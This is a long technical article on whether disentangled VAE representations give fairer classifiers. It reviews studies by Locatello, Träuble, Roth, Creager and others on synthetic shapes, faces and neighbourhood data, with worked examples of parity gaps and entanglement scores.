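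The same work helps to explain why VAEs often separate factors in synthetic images. For each image, a standard VAE encoder treats the uncertainty in each dimension as independent of the others, which pushes the decoder to give the dimensions effects on the image that are at right angles to each other. Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's distribution in a β-VAE with a more flexible one but kept the pressure towards independent dimensions. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a set of simple 3D scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of flat white shapes.

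### Why the codes varied so much

The 12,600 models cover every combination of seven datasets, six training methods, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds, which set the networks' starting values. The methods are β-VAE, FactorVAE and four related ones, all with ten-dimensional codes.

In the 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained, on average, only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Good settings did not transfer well between datasets. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another in only 59.3% of trials. Even with good settings, a developer without factor labels could not tell a good seed from a bad one.

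Stronger independence penalties generally made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, as intended, but unexpectedly made the encoder's means more correlated. The only method that avoided this penalises correlation between the means directly. Classifiers usually receive the means, so a developer can train with an independence penalty and still give the classifier a correlated code.

This variation is a problem for anyone who needs one reliable encoder, but it was useful for the fairness study because it provided codes that ranged from badly entangled to well disentangled.

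### Measuring unfairness

Four of the seven datasets are versions of dSprites: the original, one with random colours, one with noisy backgrounds and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The others are Shapes3D; Cars3D, which shows car models from different angles; and SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys under controlled lighting.

For each model, Locatello and colleagues took every pair of factors and treated one, such as an object's shape, as the target and the other, such as its size, as the sensitive attribute. They then used 10,000 labelled examples to train gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The classifier received the whole code, but neither it nor the encoder received the sensitive attribute. The experiment therefore tested whether classifiers given the whole code make predictions without using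 its sensitive part. It did not test whether deleting that part works.

Their measure of unfairness was

average over sensitive values s of TV( p(prediction), p(prediction given s) ).

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a classifier predicts a smile for 60% of women and 40% of men, and the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is 50%. Each group differs from that rate by 10 percentage points, so unfairness is 0.1, half the demographic parity gap of 0.2. Each model's final score was an average over all pairs of factors, so unfairness for a single pair could be much higher.

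Unfairness reached 15 to 25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the target and sensitive attribute were always independent. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no prediction, that would be a parity gap of 0.3 to 0.5. This conversion is only a rough guide because many factors have more than two values.

Some codes led to much fairer predictions than others, and these tended to be more disentangled. Higher disentanglement scores went with lower unfairness for every score except Modularity. The correlation was strongest for DCI disentanglement, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP. Modularity had also disagreed with the other scores in the 2018 study, so its disagreement here is not specific to fairness. A conference reviewer of the paper by Locatello and colleagues remarked that the Cars3D dataset seemed to be an exception to the overall pattern.

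### Accuracy as a rival explanation

When the target is independent of the sensitive attribute, a classifier that gets every target right has no parity gap, so any unfairness must come from mistakes. For a yes-or-no target and two groups of equal size, the parity gap is at most twice the error rate, so a classifier with 90% accuracy cannot have a gap above 0.2. The mixing encoder in the coin example reached that limit on independent coins. A code that preserves more information about the target could therefore make predictions fairer simply because the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

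Disentanglement scores often rise with accuracy, so Locatello and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy. For each model, they found the five others closest in accuracy and subtracted their average disentanglement and unfairness scores from the model's own. The differences showed whether a model was more disentangled, and fairer, than others of similar accuracy.

After the adjustment, the link between the two was weaker but did not disappear overall. It did disappear for Modularity, the BetaVAE score and the FactorVAE score on Shapes3D, and for Modularity, MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on SmallNORB. DCI disentanglement had been the best indicator before the adjustment, but it failed on SmallNORB, the only dataset of photographs. A single dataset can't show that photographs were the reason, but the result is cause to doubt that the score is reliable outside rendered images.

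"On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations" also tested whether accuracy can be used to choose a fair model when nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute. In each trial, the researchers picked a dataset, a seed, a target and a sensitive attribute at random, trained a classifier on every available representation, and compared the most accurate classifier with a random one. The most accurate classifier was fairer 84.2% of the time. The researchers suggested that disentanglement might improve both accuracy and fairness. They warned that choosing by accuracy would be safe only if nothing else affected both, which they thought unlikely.

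The limit on the parity gap offers a simpler explanation, since fewer mistakes lower the maximum possible unfairness, whatever the code looks like. It also suggests that the rule would fail on correlated data. With the correlated coins, the parity gap of a classifier that uses only the target part grows with its accuracy, so choosing the most accurate one also gives the largest gap.

*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) described a better way to choose a model. The encoder trains on pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby video frames, with no labels for which ones. For each pair, it finds the dimensions of the representation that barely differ and averages them, so both images have the same values there. Models that reconstructed such pairs well also tended to be fairer, and this link was as strong as the one between disentanglement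 scores and fairness. A developer could therefore pick a fairer model without labels for the target or the sensitive attribute.

Pairs of faces are less helpful. The accompanying proof requires that, for each factor, the sets of factors shared by two different pairs sometimes overlap in that factor alone. Two video frames of one person always share gender, race and, for practical purposes, age, so such pairs can separate these attributes from the smile but not from each other.

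### A perfect classifier on an ambiguous image

Locatello and colleagues also proved that a "perfect" classifier can violate demographic parity even when the target and sensitive attribute are independent. In their counterexample, the image is a single yes-or-no value that is "yes" only when the target and sensitive attribute are both "yes".

In a hypothetical dataset of 120 people, 30 are smiling women, 30 are unsmiling women, 30 are smiling men and 30 are unsmiling men. Each photograph is a single pixel, white for a smiling woman and black for everyone else. A white pixel always means a smile. Of the 90 people with a black pixel, 30 are smiling, so the probability of a smile given a black pixel is 1/3.

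The theorem calls a classifier perfect if its predictions have these same probabilities. It predicts a smile for every white pixel and for a random third of the black ones. The results are:

| Group | People | Really smiling | Predicted to smile | Rate of predicted smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 2/3 |
| Men | 60 | 30 | 20 | 1/3 |

The parity gap is 1/3, although women and men smile equally often. This classifier is "perfect" in the sense that it uses the pixel's information faithfully, but it is right for only 80 of the 120 people. A classifier that always picks the likelier answer is right for 90 people, but it predicts a smile for half the women and none of the men, which widens the gap to 1/2.

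The problem is that the image shows women's smiles but hides men's, and no encoder can restore information the pixel lacks. Any classifier with a parity gap of zero has to ignore the pixel and guess. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this and called the result a worst case in which disentanglement may not help either. If an image clearly shows both smile and gender, a classifier can recover the smile exactly from any code that loses no information, even a thoroughly entangled one, and its parity gap is then zero.

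The example still suggests how a real encoder could produce unfairness from clear images. A VAE compresses an image into a code of a few noisy numbers, losing some detail. If it preserves smiles better in women's faces than in men's, the code becomes ambiguous in the same way as the pixel. The classifier can then no longer fully undo the mixing of factors, so the mixing matters.

### From independent factors to real data

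Because the factors were independent, the experiment could measure unfairness that arises in the image, the encoder or the classifier, but not unfairness that comes from a correlation between the target and the sensitive attribute. In the coin example, such a correlation was enough to produce a large parity gap even with a perfectly aligned encoder. A high DCI score is therefore a reason to expect fair predictions only when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent.

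Independence also means that changing a factor has the same effect on a classifier's predictions as selecting images by that factor. For example, rendering the same scenes with a larger object gives the same distribution of predictions as selecting existing images of larger objects. In a photo collection, the women may have longer hair and smile more than the men. Selecting photos of women could then change the predictions because of hair or smiles, even if altering gender alone would have no effect.

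The finding is also a correlation across models, and Locatello and colleagues cautioned that a different collection of methods and settings might show a different relationship. The 12,600 models cover only seven datasets, four of which show the same shapes, so the test is less broad than it may seem. A more direct test would change how disentangled a code is while holding as much else as possible fixed. Simon and colleagues came close to this design when they altered one part of a β-VAE, but they did not measure fairness.

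Locatello's conclusions became more guarded. The 2019 paper said disentangled codes allowed fairer classifiers "regardless of their accuracy", but two years later Locatello wrote that they "might help". The later work also said that most disentanglement experiments used "toy-like data sets" and that the practical benefit of better scores on them was unclear. By then, Träuble and colleagues had begun to test synthetic images with correlated factors, which the earlier test had left out, and found that the encoders learned the correlations too.

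## Synthetic images with correlated factors, and transfer to real images

When factors are independent, an aligned code fits the images exactly as well as countless mixed ones. Träuble and colleagues proved in 2021 that a standard VAE can fit the images better with a mixed code than with an aligned one if the factors are correlated, and they trained 4,260 models to find out how much this matters in practice.

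### Why correlated factors favour a mixed code

Suppose body height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8 in a set of photographs, and a VAE stores each in its own dimension. The VAE's prior treats the dimensions as independent, so the VAE draws each one separately to generate a new person, and would produce tall people with tiny feet far more often than they appear in the data. Now suppose one dimension stores the sum of the two measurements, in standard units, and the other stores their difference. If the measurements jointly follow a bell curve, the sum and difference are independent. Drawing them separately then gives people with realistic proportions, but each dimension responds to both height and foot length.

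Proposition 1, the paper's main theoretical result, makes the argument general. It compares the true distribution of the factors, p*(c), with the distribution that the model implies when it draws a code from its prior and converts it into factors. If f is the smooth, reversible function that turns factors into a code, the implied distribution is

p_model(c) = p(f(c)) × |det J(c)|,

where p is the prior and J is the matrix of derivatives of each dimension with respect to each factor. The determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space.

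Training rewards the model for giving real images a high probability. If each image reveals its factors exactly, the model falls short of the best possible average log-probability by

KL( p*(c) ‖ p_model(c) ),

which is zero only when the two distributions match. In an aligned code, each dimension depends on one factor, so J has a single non-zero entry in each row and column. Its determinant is then a product of terms that each involve one factor. The prior is also a product of this kind, so p_model(c) treats the factors as independent. The real factors are not independent, so the distributions cannot match. A mixed code can reach the optimum, because the proposition assumes that some smooth, reversible function turns the true distribution of the factors into the prior.

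An aligned code has a shortfall of at least the mutual information between the factors. This is 0.74 bits per image for height and foot length, and 0.278 bits for the two coins that agree 80% of the time. An aligned target part also leaks 0.278 bits about gender. Training favours a mixed code more strongly when an aligned one would leak more.

The result depends on the fixed prior with independent dimensions. If the prior had the same correlations as the factors, an aligned code could match the data perfectly. The proposition also covers only the best possible fit. A fraction of a bit per image has a weak effect on training, and other features of VAE training, such as the tendency to learn dimensions whose effects are at right angles, can favour alignment. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

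### What encoders learned from correlated images

Träuble and colleagues created correlations by choosing which synthetic images to train on. For one pair of factors at a time, they sampled combinations with probability proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²) ),

where α puts both factors on the same scale. A small σ means that large values of one factor almost always come with large values of the other. The researchers set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range, and also trained on independent factors for comparison. For continuous factors, these settings correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

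The images came from Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding an object. For each dataset and correlation strength, the researchers trained 180 models, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings per method and five seeds per setting. They trained 2,880 models in this part of the study.

They used a pairwise entanglement score to measure how badly a code mixed two factors. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how important each dimension was for each prediction. They then linked every factor to the dimensions whose importance for it reached a threshold. Two factors count as merged if a chain of links connects them. Raising the threshold removes links, and the score is the highest threshold at which the pair is still merged. For example, if a single dimension has an importance of 0.38 for size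 and 0.45 for viewing angle, and nothing else connects the two, their score is 0.38.

The table gives average scores for the correlated pair. The last column gives the median score for the other pairs in the same models.

| Images | Correlated pair | Independent | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size, viewing angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.08–0.09 |
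| Shapes3D | Object colour, object size | – | – | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, viewing angle | – | – | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites | Orientation, horizontal position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Two movements of the arm | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D, the encoders clearly learned the correlation. The effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, possibly because the encoders already separated factors less well there, as the higher scores for other pairs suggest.

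The change was especially large for FactorVAE, which directly penalises dependence between dimensions. Its average score for object size and viewing angle rose from 0.03 with independent factors to 0.48 at the strongest correlation, while β-VAE's rose from 0.08 to 0.38. This fits Proposition 1, since a stronger penalty on dependence should favour mixed codes more when the factors are correlated.

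Global disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem. Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D with the strongest correlation between object size and viewing angle, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors. One of its dimensions made the object larger while turning the view, and another captured departures from that pattern, like the sum and difference of height and foot length.

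A global score can hide this because it averages over all the factors. Suppose a code has six equally important dimensions for six factors. Four dimensions each respond to a single factor, and the other two each respond equally to gender and smile. Each mixed dimension has a DCI disentanglement of 1 − log₆ 2 ≈ 0.61, so the whole code still scores 0.87. Despite the high score, a developer who wanted to delete gender and predict smiles would have no dimension that encodes gender alone.

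The researchers also used the 2019 study's total-variation measure of unfairness, applied only to the two correlated factors, to measure how much predictions of one depended on the other. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

The mixed codes still contained the information needed to tell the factors apart. Träuble and colleagues tested the best-scoring Shapes3D model on images of large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with large objects in training. The model reconstructed these images well, and their codes extended the grid formed by the codes of the training images. The grid was tilted relative to the dimensions of the code, which suggests a simple correction might be enough to align it with them.

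### Correcting the code with labels or image pairs

The correction needs a small set of images with labels for both correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues used these labels to find the two dimensions that mixed the factors, and then fit a linear regression from those dimensions to the factors. They replaced the two original dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images out of the 480,000 in Shapes3D, the average entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation. With 1,000 or 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15, still about twice the score of the other pairs. At the middle strength, 100 labels reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10.

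The linear correction fails when the mixture extends beyond two dimensions, or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network can do better in these cases. Correction also requires someone to record the sensitive attribute for the labelled images, which is a drawback for fairness work. Even a perfect correction closes the encoder gap but not the data gap.

Pairs of images can help without any factor labels. In this method, which Locatello also used to choose fairer models, the encoder averages the dimensions that barely differ between two images. Here each pair differed in exactly one randomly chosen factor. If that factor was one of the two correlated ones, the researchers drew its new value from those typical for the other factor's current value. An object seen from a particular angle might therefore change only slightly in size, so the pairs preserved the correlation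 in the data.

Even so, the resulting codes were much better aligned, often with a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was. Unfairness fell sharply, sometimes to zero. An accurate classifier could not have reached zero unfairness on correlated test images, so the test images probably had independent factors. In that case, the unfairness measured in this study came from the encoder.

Image pairs are much harder to obtain for gender or race, because two photographs of one person share both, and photographs of two people usually differ in face shape, hair, age and many other factors. Träuble and colleagues acknowledged that changing a sensitive attribute in this way may be impossible.

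### Methods that do not assume independence

Giving a VAE a correlated prior would remove the pressure against aligned codes without adding any pressure towards them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tried to add that pressure by assuming that each factor equals some function of its causes plus independent noise. It proved that, even under this assumption, images alone do not rule out a mixed code.

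For example, suppose foot length equals the usual length for a person's height plus some random variation. One dimension could store height and the other only that variation. The two dimensions are independent, so they satisfy the causal assumption as two factors with no causes. But the second dimension depends on both height and foot length, because it is foot length minus the usual length for that height. In tests on simulated images, Ong and colleagues found that their method tended to recover the true causal structure, although this isn't guaranteed.

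Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS), from Roth and colleagues, requires only that every combination of two dimensions' values be possible, however rare, which is a weaker condition than independence. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. HFS therefore allows correlation of any strength, as long as it does not rule out a combination.

During training, HFS compares the codes in a batch two dimensions at a time. It forms every combination of the values that occur in those dimensions and measures how far each combination is from the nearest code in the batch. The largest distance is the penalty for that pair. If two factors each take the values 0 and 1 and all four combinations occur, an aligned code has a penalty of zero. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the four points into a diamond. Some combinations of their coordinates, such as the corners of the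 box around the diamond, then have no code nearby, and the penalty rises to 0.71.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on images with correlated factors and tested them on images with independent factors. The table shows median DCI disentanglement for β-VAE with and without the HFS penalty. Correlations between pairs of factors used σ = 0.1, which is stronger than any setting in the 2021 study. In the last column, one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

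| Images | Method | No correlation | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE with HFS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – | 0.11 |
| dSprites | β-VAE with HFS | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | – | 0.16 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
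| MPI3D | β-VAE with HFS | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

HFS improved the score in every setting, including by 67% in the last Shapes3D column. But even with HFS, three correlated pairs of factors reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.91 to 0.48. On MPI3D, the best version of the combined method set β to zero, which removes the pressure towards independent dimensions.

The HFS penalty needs no factor labels, so a developer could also use it to compare encoders on photographs. It tracked the usual disentanglement scores, but less closely when the correlations were strong. Its main requirement may fail for faces, as may the similar condition in the proof by Simon and colleagues.

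*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, published in October 2025, applies a similar idea to generated images. The method swaps randomly chosen parts of two images' codes and decodes the result. Training adjusts the encoder so that these composite images are realistic, as measured with a separate image generator, and so that encoding a composite gives back the swapped code. If one part contained half the information about an object's shape, swapping it could produce an impossible object.

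With independent factors, the compositional method achieved a DCI disentanglement of 0.84 on Shapes3D and 0.46 on MPI3D, compared with 0.72 and 0.34 for the next-best method. With three correlated pairs on Shapes3D, it scored about 0.80. This is not directly comparable with the 0.48 of β-VAE with HFS, because the compositional method used a more powerful decoder and was tested on images with correlated factors. The correlation test also covered only one dataset and three seeds. Correlations may still affect the method, because its image generator is trained on the same training images and may therefore score rare combinations of factors as less realistic than common ones.

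*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (July 2026) uses labels for the attributes it separates. Earlier supervised methods required the parts of a code to be independent among examples with the same label. This can remove useful information when a label covers several distinct subtypes, or modes. For instance, if one person usually strolls and another usually walks briskly, pace is correlated with identity even among examples labelled "walking". Making the activity part of the code independent of identity within that label may therefore remove information about pace, which helps distinguish a brisk walk from a run.

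The new method, CoDID, requires independence only within each mode. It finds the modes by clustering the activity part of the code, and repeats the clustering as training improves the code. The paper proves that if a cluster mistakenly combines modes that are correlated with the other attribute, forcing independence within it must remove information about the mode or the other attribute. CoDID therefore learns weights that limit this loss and help split such clusters.

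CoDID was tested on seven datasets, including coloured digits, motion-sensor recordings and signals from faulty machines. The tests measured how accurately it predicted an attribute whose correlation with another attribute changed after training. On average, it was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on each dataset and 10.3 points more accurate than an ordinary supervised model. In the digit test, which involved telling odd numbers from even ones after their correlation with colour had reversed, CoDID was 85.2% accurate and the ordinary model 79.2%.

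HFS was less accurate than the ordinary model on six of the seven datasets, with 66.5% on the digits. Its gains in the earlier study were in alignment, measured in codes learned without labels, so the two results don't conflict. Better alignment on rendered shapes may therefore not lead to more reliable predictions elsewhere.

### From synthetic images to photographs

Synthetic images come with the factor labels and image pairs that photographs usually lack. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) tested whether an encoder could learn alignment from synthetic images and keep it when applied to photographs. They trained 20 encoders on each source dataset, using pairs of images that differed in one factor. They then applied the encoders to new images, before and after further training without factor labels.

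One set of photographs, Coil100, shows 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. The researchers also rotated and resized these photographs digitally, so that all four labelled factors were independent. The other set, RGBD-Objects, shows household objects, some partly hidden, against cluttered backgrounds. Only category, camera height and viewing angle were labelled, although other factors such as lighting and background also varied.

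To measure alignment, Dapueto and colleagues designed a score called OMES, which also uses pairs of images that differ in one factor. Suppose that factor is size. A dimension that ignores size has the same value for both images in a pair, so across many pairs the two values have a correlation of 1. A dimension that records only size has unrelated values, with a correlation near zero. The association between a dimension and a factor is

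1 − |correlation between the two images' values|.

Calculating this for every dimension and factor gives a matrix. OMES then combines two scores, which both compare the matrix with an ideal pattern of ones and zeros. The overlap score measures whether each dimension responds to only one factor, and the multiple encoding score measures whether each factor affects only one dimension. If a dimension has an association of 0.9 with size and 0.1 with colour, its average distance from the ideal is 0.1 and its overlap score is 0.9. If its association with colour were 0.8, the overlap score would be 0.55.

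OMES does not need a trained classifier, but correlation can still distort it. Suppose size and viewing angle follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and each pair contains two sizes typical for the same angle. The two sizes then have a correlation of 0.64, so even a dimension that records size perfectly has an association of only 0.36. OMES therefore needs images in which the factors vary independently, as do the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

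Dapueto and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict each factor, either from the whole code or from the one dimension most strongly associated with it. The table shows some of their results before further training. The encoders in the first two rows learned from plain dSprites, and the others from dSprites with random colours.

| New images | Factor (number of values) | Accuracy, whole code | Accuracy, best dimension |
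|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dSprites | Shape (3) | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| Coloured dSprites | Horizontal position (32) | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Coil100 | Size (9) | 38.6% | 33.2% |
| Coil100 | Rotation in the image plane (18) | 34.6% | 11.5% |
| Coil100 | Object (100) | 23.3% | 13.4% |
| RGBD-Objects | Category (51) | 86.4% | 36.7% |
| RGBD-Objects | Camera height (4) | 63.7% | 48.6% |

Much of the information about the factors was still present when the encoders were applied to photographs, but it was mostly no longer separated into individual dimensions. Size was an exception, since one dimension predicted it almost as well as the whole code. Size also varies in dSprites, and the researchers concluded that factors transfer better when they look similar in both datasets. Predictions of 3D viewing angle, which dSprites does not contain, were no better than chance. Encoders trained on Shapes3D, whose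 scenes vary in viewing angle, did no better at recognising it in Coil100.

Encoders trained on plain dSprites had a DCI disentanglement of 0.43 on the coloured version. DCI disentanglement was 0.10 for the transfer from coloured dSprites to Coil100 and 0.08 for the transfer to RGBD-Objects. On RGBD-Objects, the overlap score was about 0.35, close to the 0.33 of a code in which every dimension responds fully to all three labelled factors. The overlap score may understate how well the encoder separates the factors, because lighting and background can also differ within a pair of photographs, and their effects are then counted as a response to the labelled factor.

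Further training on the photographs added information to the code but did little to disentangle it. On Coil100, it raised object recognition accuracy from 23.3% to 44.2% with the whole code, but only from 13.4% to 13.5% with the single best dimension. Encoders trained on photographs from the start also disentangled poorly, with a DCI disentanglement of just 0.04 when trained on Coil100 and applied to RGBD-Objects.

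The code remains informative, but no single dimension holds most of the information about a factor, which is a problem for a method that deletes the sensitive attribute. If gender were encoded like object category in RGBD-Objects, deleting the dimension that best encodes it would probably leave much of the information about gender in the others. The experiment did not include faces, so it can't show how gender itself would transfer.

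The 2026 tests of CoDID included photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The model had to distinguish working dogs from pets. The researchers selected training photographs in which this label was correlated with whether the dog was indoors or outdoors, then reversed the correlation in the test photographs. CoDID was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for an ordinary supervised model and 46.8% for HFS, which did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

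CoDID did not fully separate the two attributes. On photographs where the attributes were independent, the mutual information between the two parts of its code was 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary model. The ideal value is zero. CoDID's clusters matched the dogs' breeds only 26% of the time, compared with 82% for the numbers in the digit images. The photographs were real, but the researchers had chosen the correlation and had labels for both attributes. A collection of portraits can contain many more correlations, including some with features that nobody has labelled.

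## Deleting the sensitive dimensions in neighbourhood, face and credit data

Photographs and census tables contain correlations that no researcher chose, but they often come with labels for the sensitive attribute. In 2019, Creager and colleagues used such labels to train the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which encodes attributes like gender in known dimensions of its code that a developer can then delete. FFVAE nearly eliminated the parity gap on synthetic shapes but gave mixed results on real data. In 2023, another team deleted dimensions from codes of real faces and found that a classifier could still recover much of the information about gender.

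### How the Flexibly Fair VAE works

The FFVAE encoder produces a code with two parts. The sensitive part, b, has one dimension for each sensitive attribute, such as b₁ for gender and b₂ for age. The non-sensitive part, z, holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image, such as pose, background and smile. The encoder gives a single number for each dimension of b and, as in an ordinary VAE, a range of plausible values for each dimension of z.

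Creager and colleagues wanted z to be independent of b, the dimensions of b to be independent of each other, and each dimension of b to be highly informative about its own attribute. The dimensions of z may depend on each other, because nobody plans to delete them one at a time. Training maximises the average of

log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) − γ KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) × q(b₁) × … × q(b_k) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) ),

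where x is the image and a is the list of its sensitive attributes.

The reconstruction term, log p(x | z, b), is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from both parts of the code. The predictiveness term, weighted by α, is high when each dimension of b predicts its attribute. It converts b₁ into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−b₁)), so a value of 0 means a 50% chance that the person is, say, a man, and a value of 2 means 88%. No other network processes b₁ before this prediction, so the information about gender has to be in b₁ itself.

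The independence term, weighted by γ, is FactorVAE's total correlation, except that it treats z as a single block. The last term is the usual VAE penalty for departing from the prior. The prior is a bell curve for each dimension of z and uniform for b, so in practice this penalty mainly limits how much information z can hold.

Without the predictiveness term, the method is much like FactorVAE, and no dimension has an assigned meaning. Without the independence term, b₁ would encode gender, but z could encode it too.

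A developer removes gender by deleting b₁, and protects a subgroup defined by two attributes, such as women over 60, by deleting both dimensions. This works only if the deleted dimensions capture their attributes fully. If b₁ recorded gender correctly for half the people and was random for the rest, z could record gender for the rest and still be independent of b₁.

### Independence when the attributes are correlated

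In the coin-flip example, 80% of women and 20% of men are smiling, so recording the smile in z would give information about gender, which violates the independence requirement. FFVAE therefore has to store something else in z.

One option is to rank the women by how broadly they smile, rank the men separately, and store each person's rank in z. The ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so z is independent of gender, and the decoder can recover whether someone is smiling from the rank and b₁ together. Once b₁ is deleted, a classifier can do no better than predict a smile for the top half of the ranks, which is right for 70% of people and gives a parity gap of zero.

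Another option is the code described earlier that records only whether gender and smile agree. Once b₁ is deleted, a classifier using this code can only guess. Both codes meet all three requirements, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the remaining code will be useful.

No method could do better than 70% here with a parity gap of zero. When the target and sensitive attribute are both yes-or-no, a classifier with no parity gap must have an error rate of at least

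(parity gap of a perfect classifier) × (share of people in the smaller group),

because it has to change enough predictions to bring the two groups' rates together. In the coin example, this is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The same calculation helps to explain why FFVAE did so much better on some datasets than on others.

### Audits and results on synthetic shapes

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on dSprites images in which shape was correlated with horizontal position. The sensitive attributes were shape and size, and the target was which half of the image the object was in. For comparison, they trained β-VAE and FactorVAE without labels and deleted the dimension most correlated with the sensitive attribute.

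When the sensitive attribute was shape, FFVAE closed the parity gap almost completely and lost very little accuracy, while the other methods reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05. When the sensitive attribute was size, which was not correlated with position, every method was accurate and had a small gap. FFVAE also matched or beat the others almost everywhere on groups defined by both shape and size.

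This was a fairly easy test, because parity required little loss of accuracy. As printed, the paper's sampling rule implies that squares made up about 14% of the images and that a perfect classifier would have had a parity gap of about 0.3. Closing that gap lowers accuracy by at least 0.3 × 14%, or about 4 percentage points, compared with 30 in the coin example.

Creager and colleagues also audited the codes with new classifiers. The predictiveness audit measures how well a classifier can predict shape from shape's own dimension, and the disentanglement audit measures how well one can predict shape from the rest of the code. A good code gives a low error in the first audit and a high error in the second.

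A high error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the other factors reveal about shape through their correlation with it. The researchers therefore trained another classifier to predict shape from only the true values of the other five dSprites factors. A code that recorded those five factors perfectly would leak at least as much about shape as the values themselves do. FactorVAE's code leaked slightly less, and FFVAE's leaked less still as α increased.

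The remaining FFVAE code therefore revealed less about an object's shape than the object's actual position and other properties did. Perhaps z recorded position relative to what was typical for the shape, like the ranks in the smile example, or recorded it imprecisely. In either case, the result shows that FFVAE can reduce the data gap, which an aligned code cannot do, as well as the encoder gap.

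In a separate test, the researchers trained on the correlated images and computed MIG on independent ones. MIG rose with α, which suggests that the labels also improved alignment. The effect of γ was less clear because training became unstable when γ was large and α was small.

### Neighbourhood statistics

Creager and colleagues published those audits only for dSprites. On real data, they reported the accuracy and parity gap of classifiers trained on the edited code. One dataset was Communities and Crime, which has about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US communities ("neighbourhoods" in the paper). The target was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes were the percentage of residents who are Black, the average income of Black residents, and the percentage of residents who do not speak English well.

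These attributes describe places, so parity here means that a classifier predicts high crime equally often for communities with many Black residents and communities with few. It does not directly measure how the classifier would treat an individual.

The table contains many potential proxies. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) page, the dataset's compilers included any variable with a plausible connection to crime. Violent crime has a correlation of 0.63 with the percentage of Black residents, −0.68 with the percentage of white residents (which was not one of the three sensitive attributes), and −0.74 with the percentage of children living with two parents. An encoder that records such columns accurately will still leak information about race after the designated dimension is deleted.

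The three sensitive attributes were also somewhat correlated with each other, so FFVAE could not make their dimensions both fully predictive and independent. Creager and colleagues said that disentanglement research offered little guidance on correlated attributes.

FFVAE was generally more accurate than the methods that received no labels, of which FactorVAE was usually the best. But FFVAE did not have the best trade-off between accuracy and parity for every subgroup. Its higher accuracy may come partly from the labels, since race and income help predict the recorded crime rate.

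### Celebrity faces

For CelebA, Creager and colleagues used the labels "Male", "Chubby" and "Eyeglasses" as sensitive attributes and "Heavy Makeup" as the target. They chose these three partly because they are more weakly related to one another than other possible trios are. They evaluated three groups defined by single attributes and 12 defined by pairs, such as men without glasses.

Even so, the three are far from independent. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image representations, reports that 42% of CelebA's training images are labelled "Male", compared with 88% of those labelled "Chubby" and 79% of those labelled "Eyeglasses". Some subgroups are also small. Only about 1,160 of the 162,770 training images show women labelled "Chubby".

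The target, heavy makeup, is a strong proxy for gender. According to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), practically everyone in CelebA with the heavy-makeup label is a woman. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of −0.667 between "Heavy Makeup" and "Male". This correlation and the number of images with each label imply that about 66% of the women and almost none of the men have the makeup label. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity gap of about 0.66, and its predictions alone would be enough to guess gender correctly 80% of the time.

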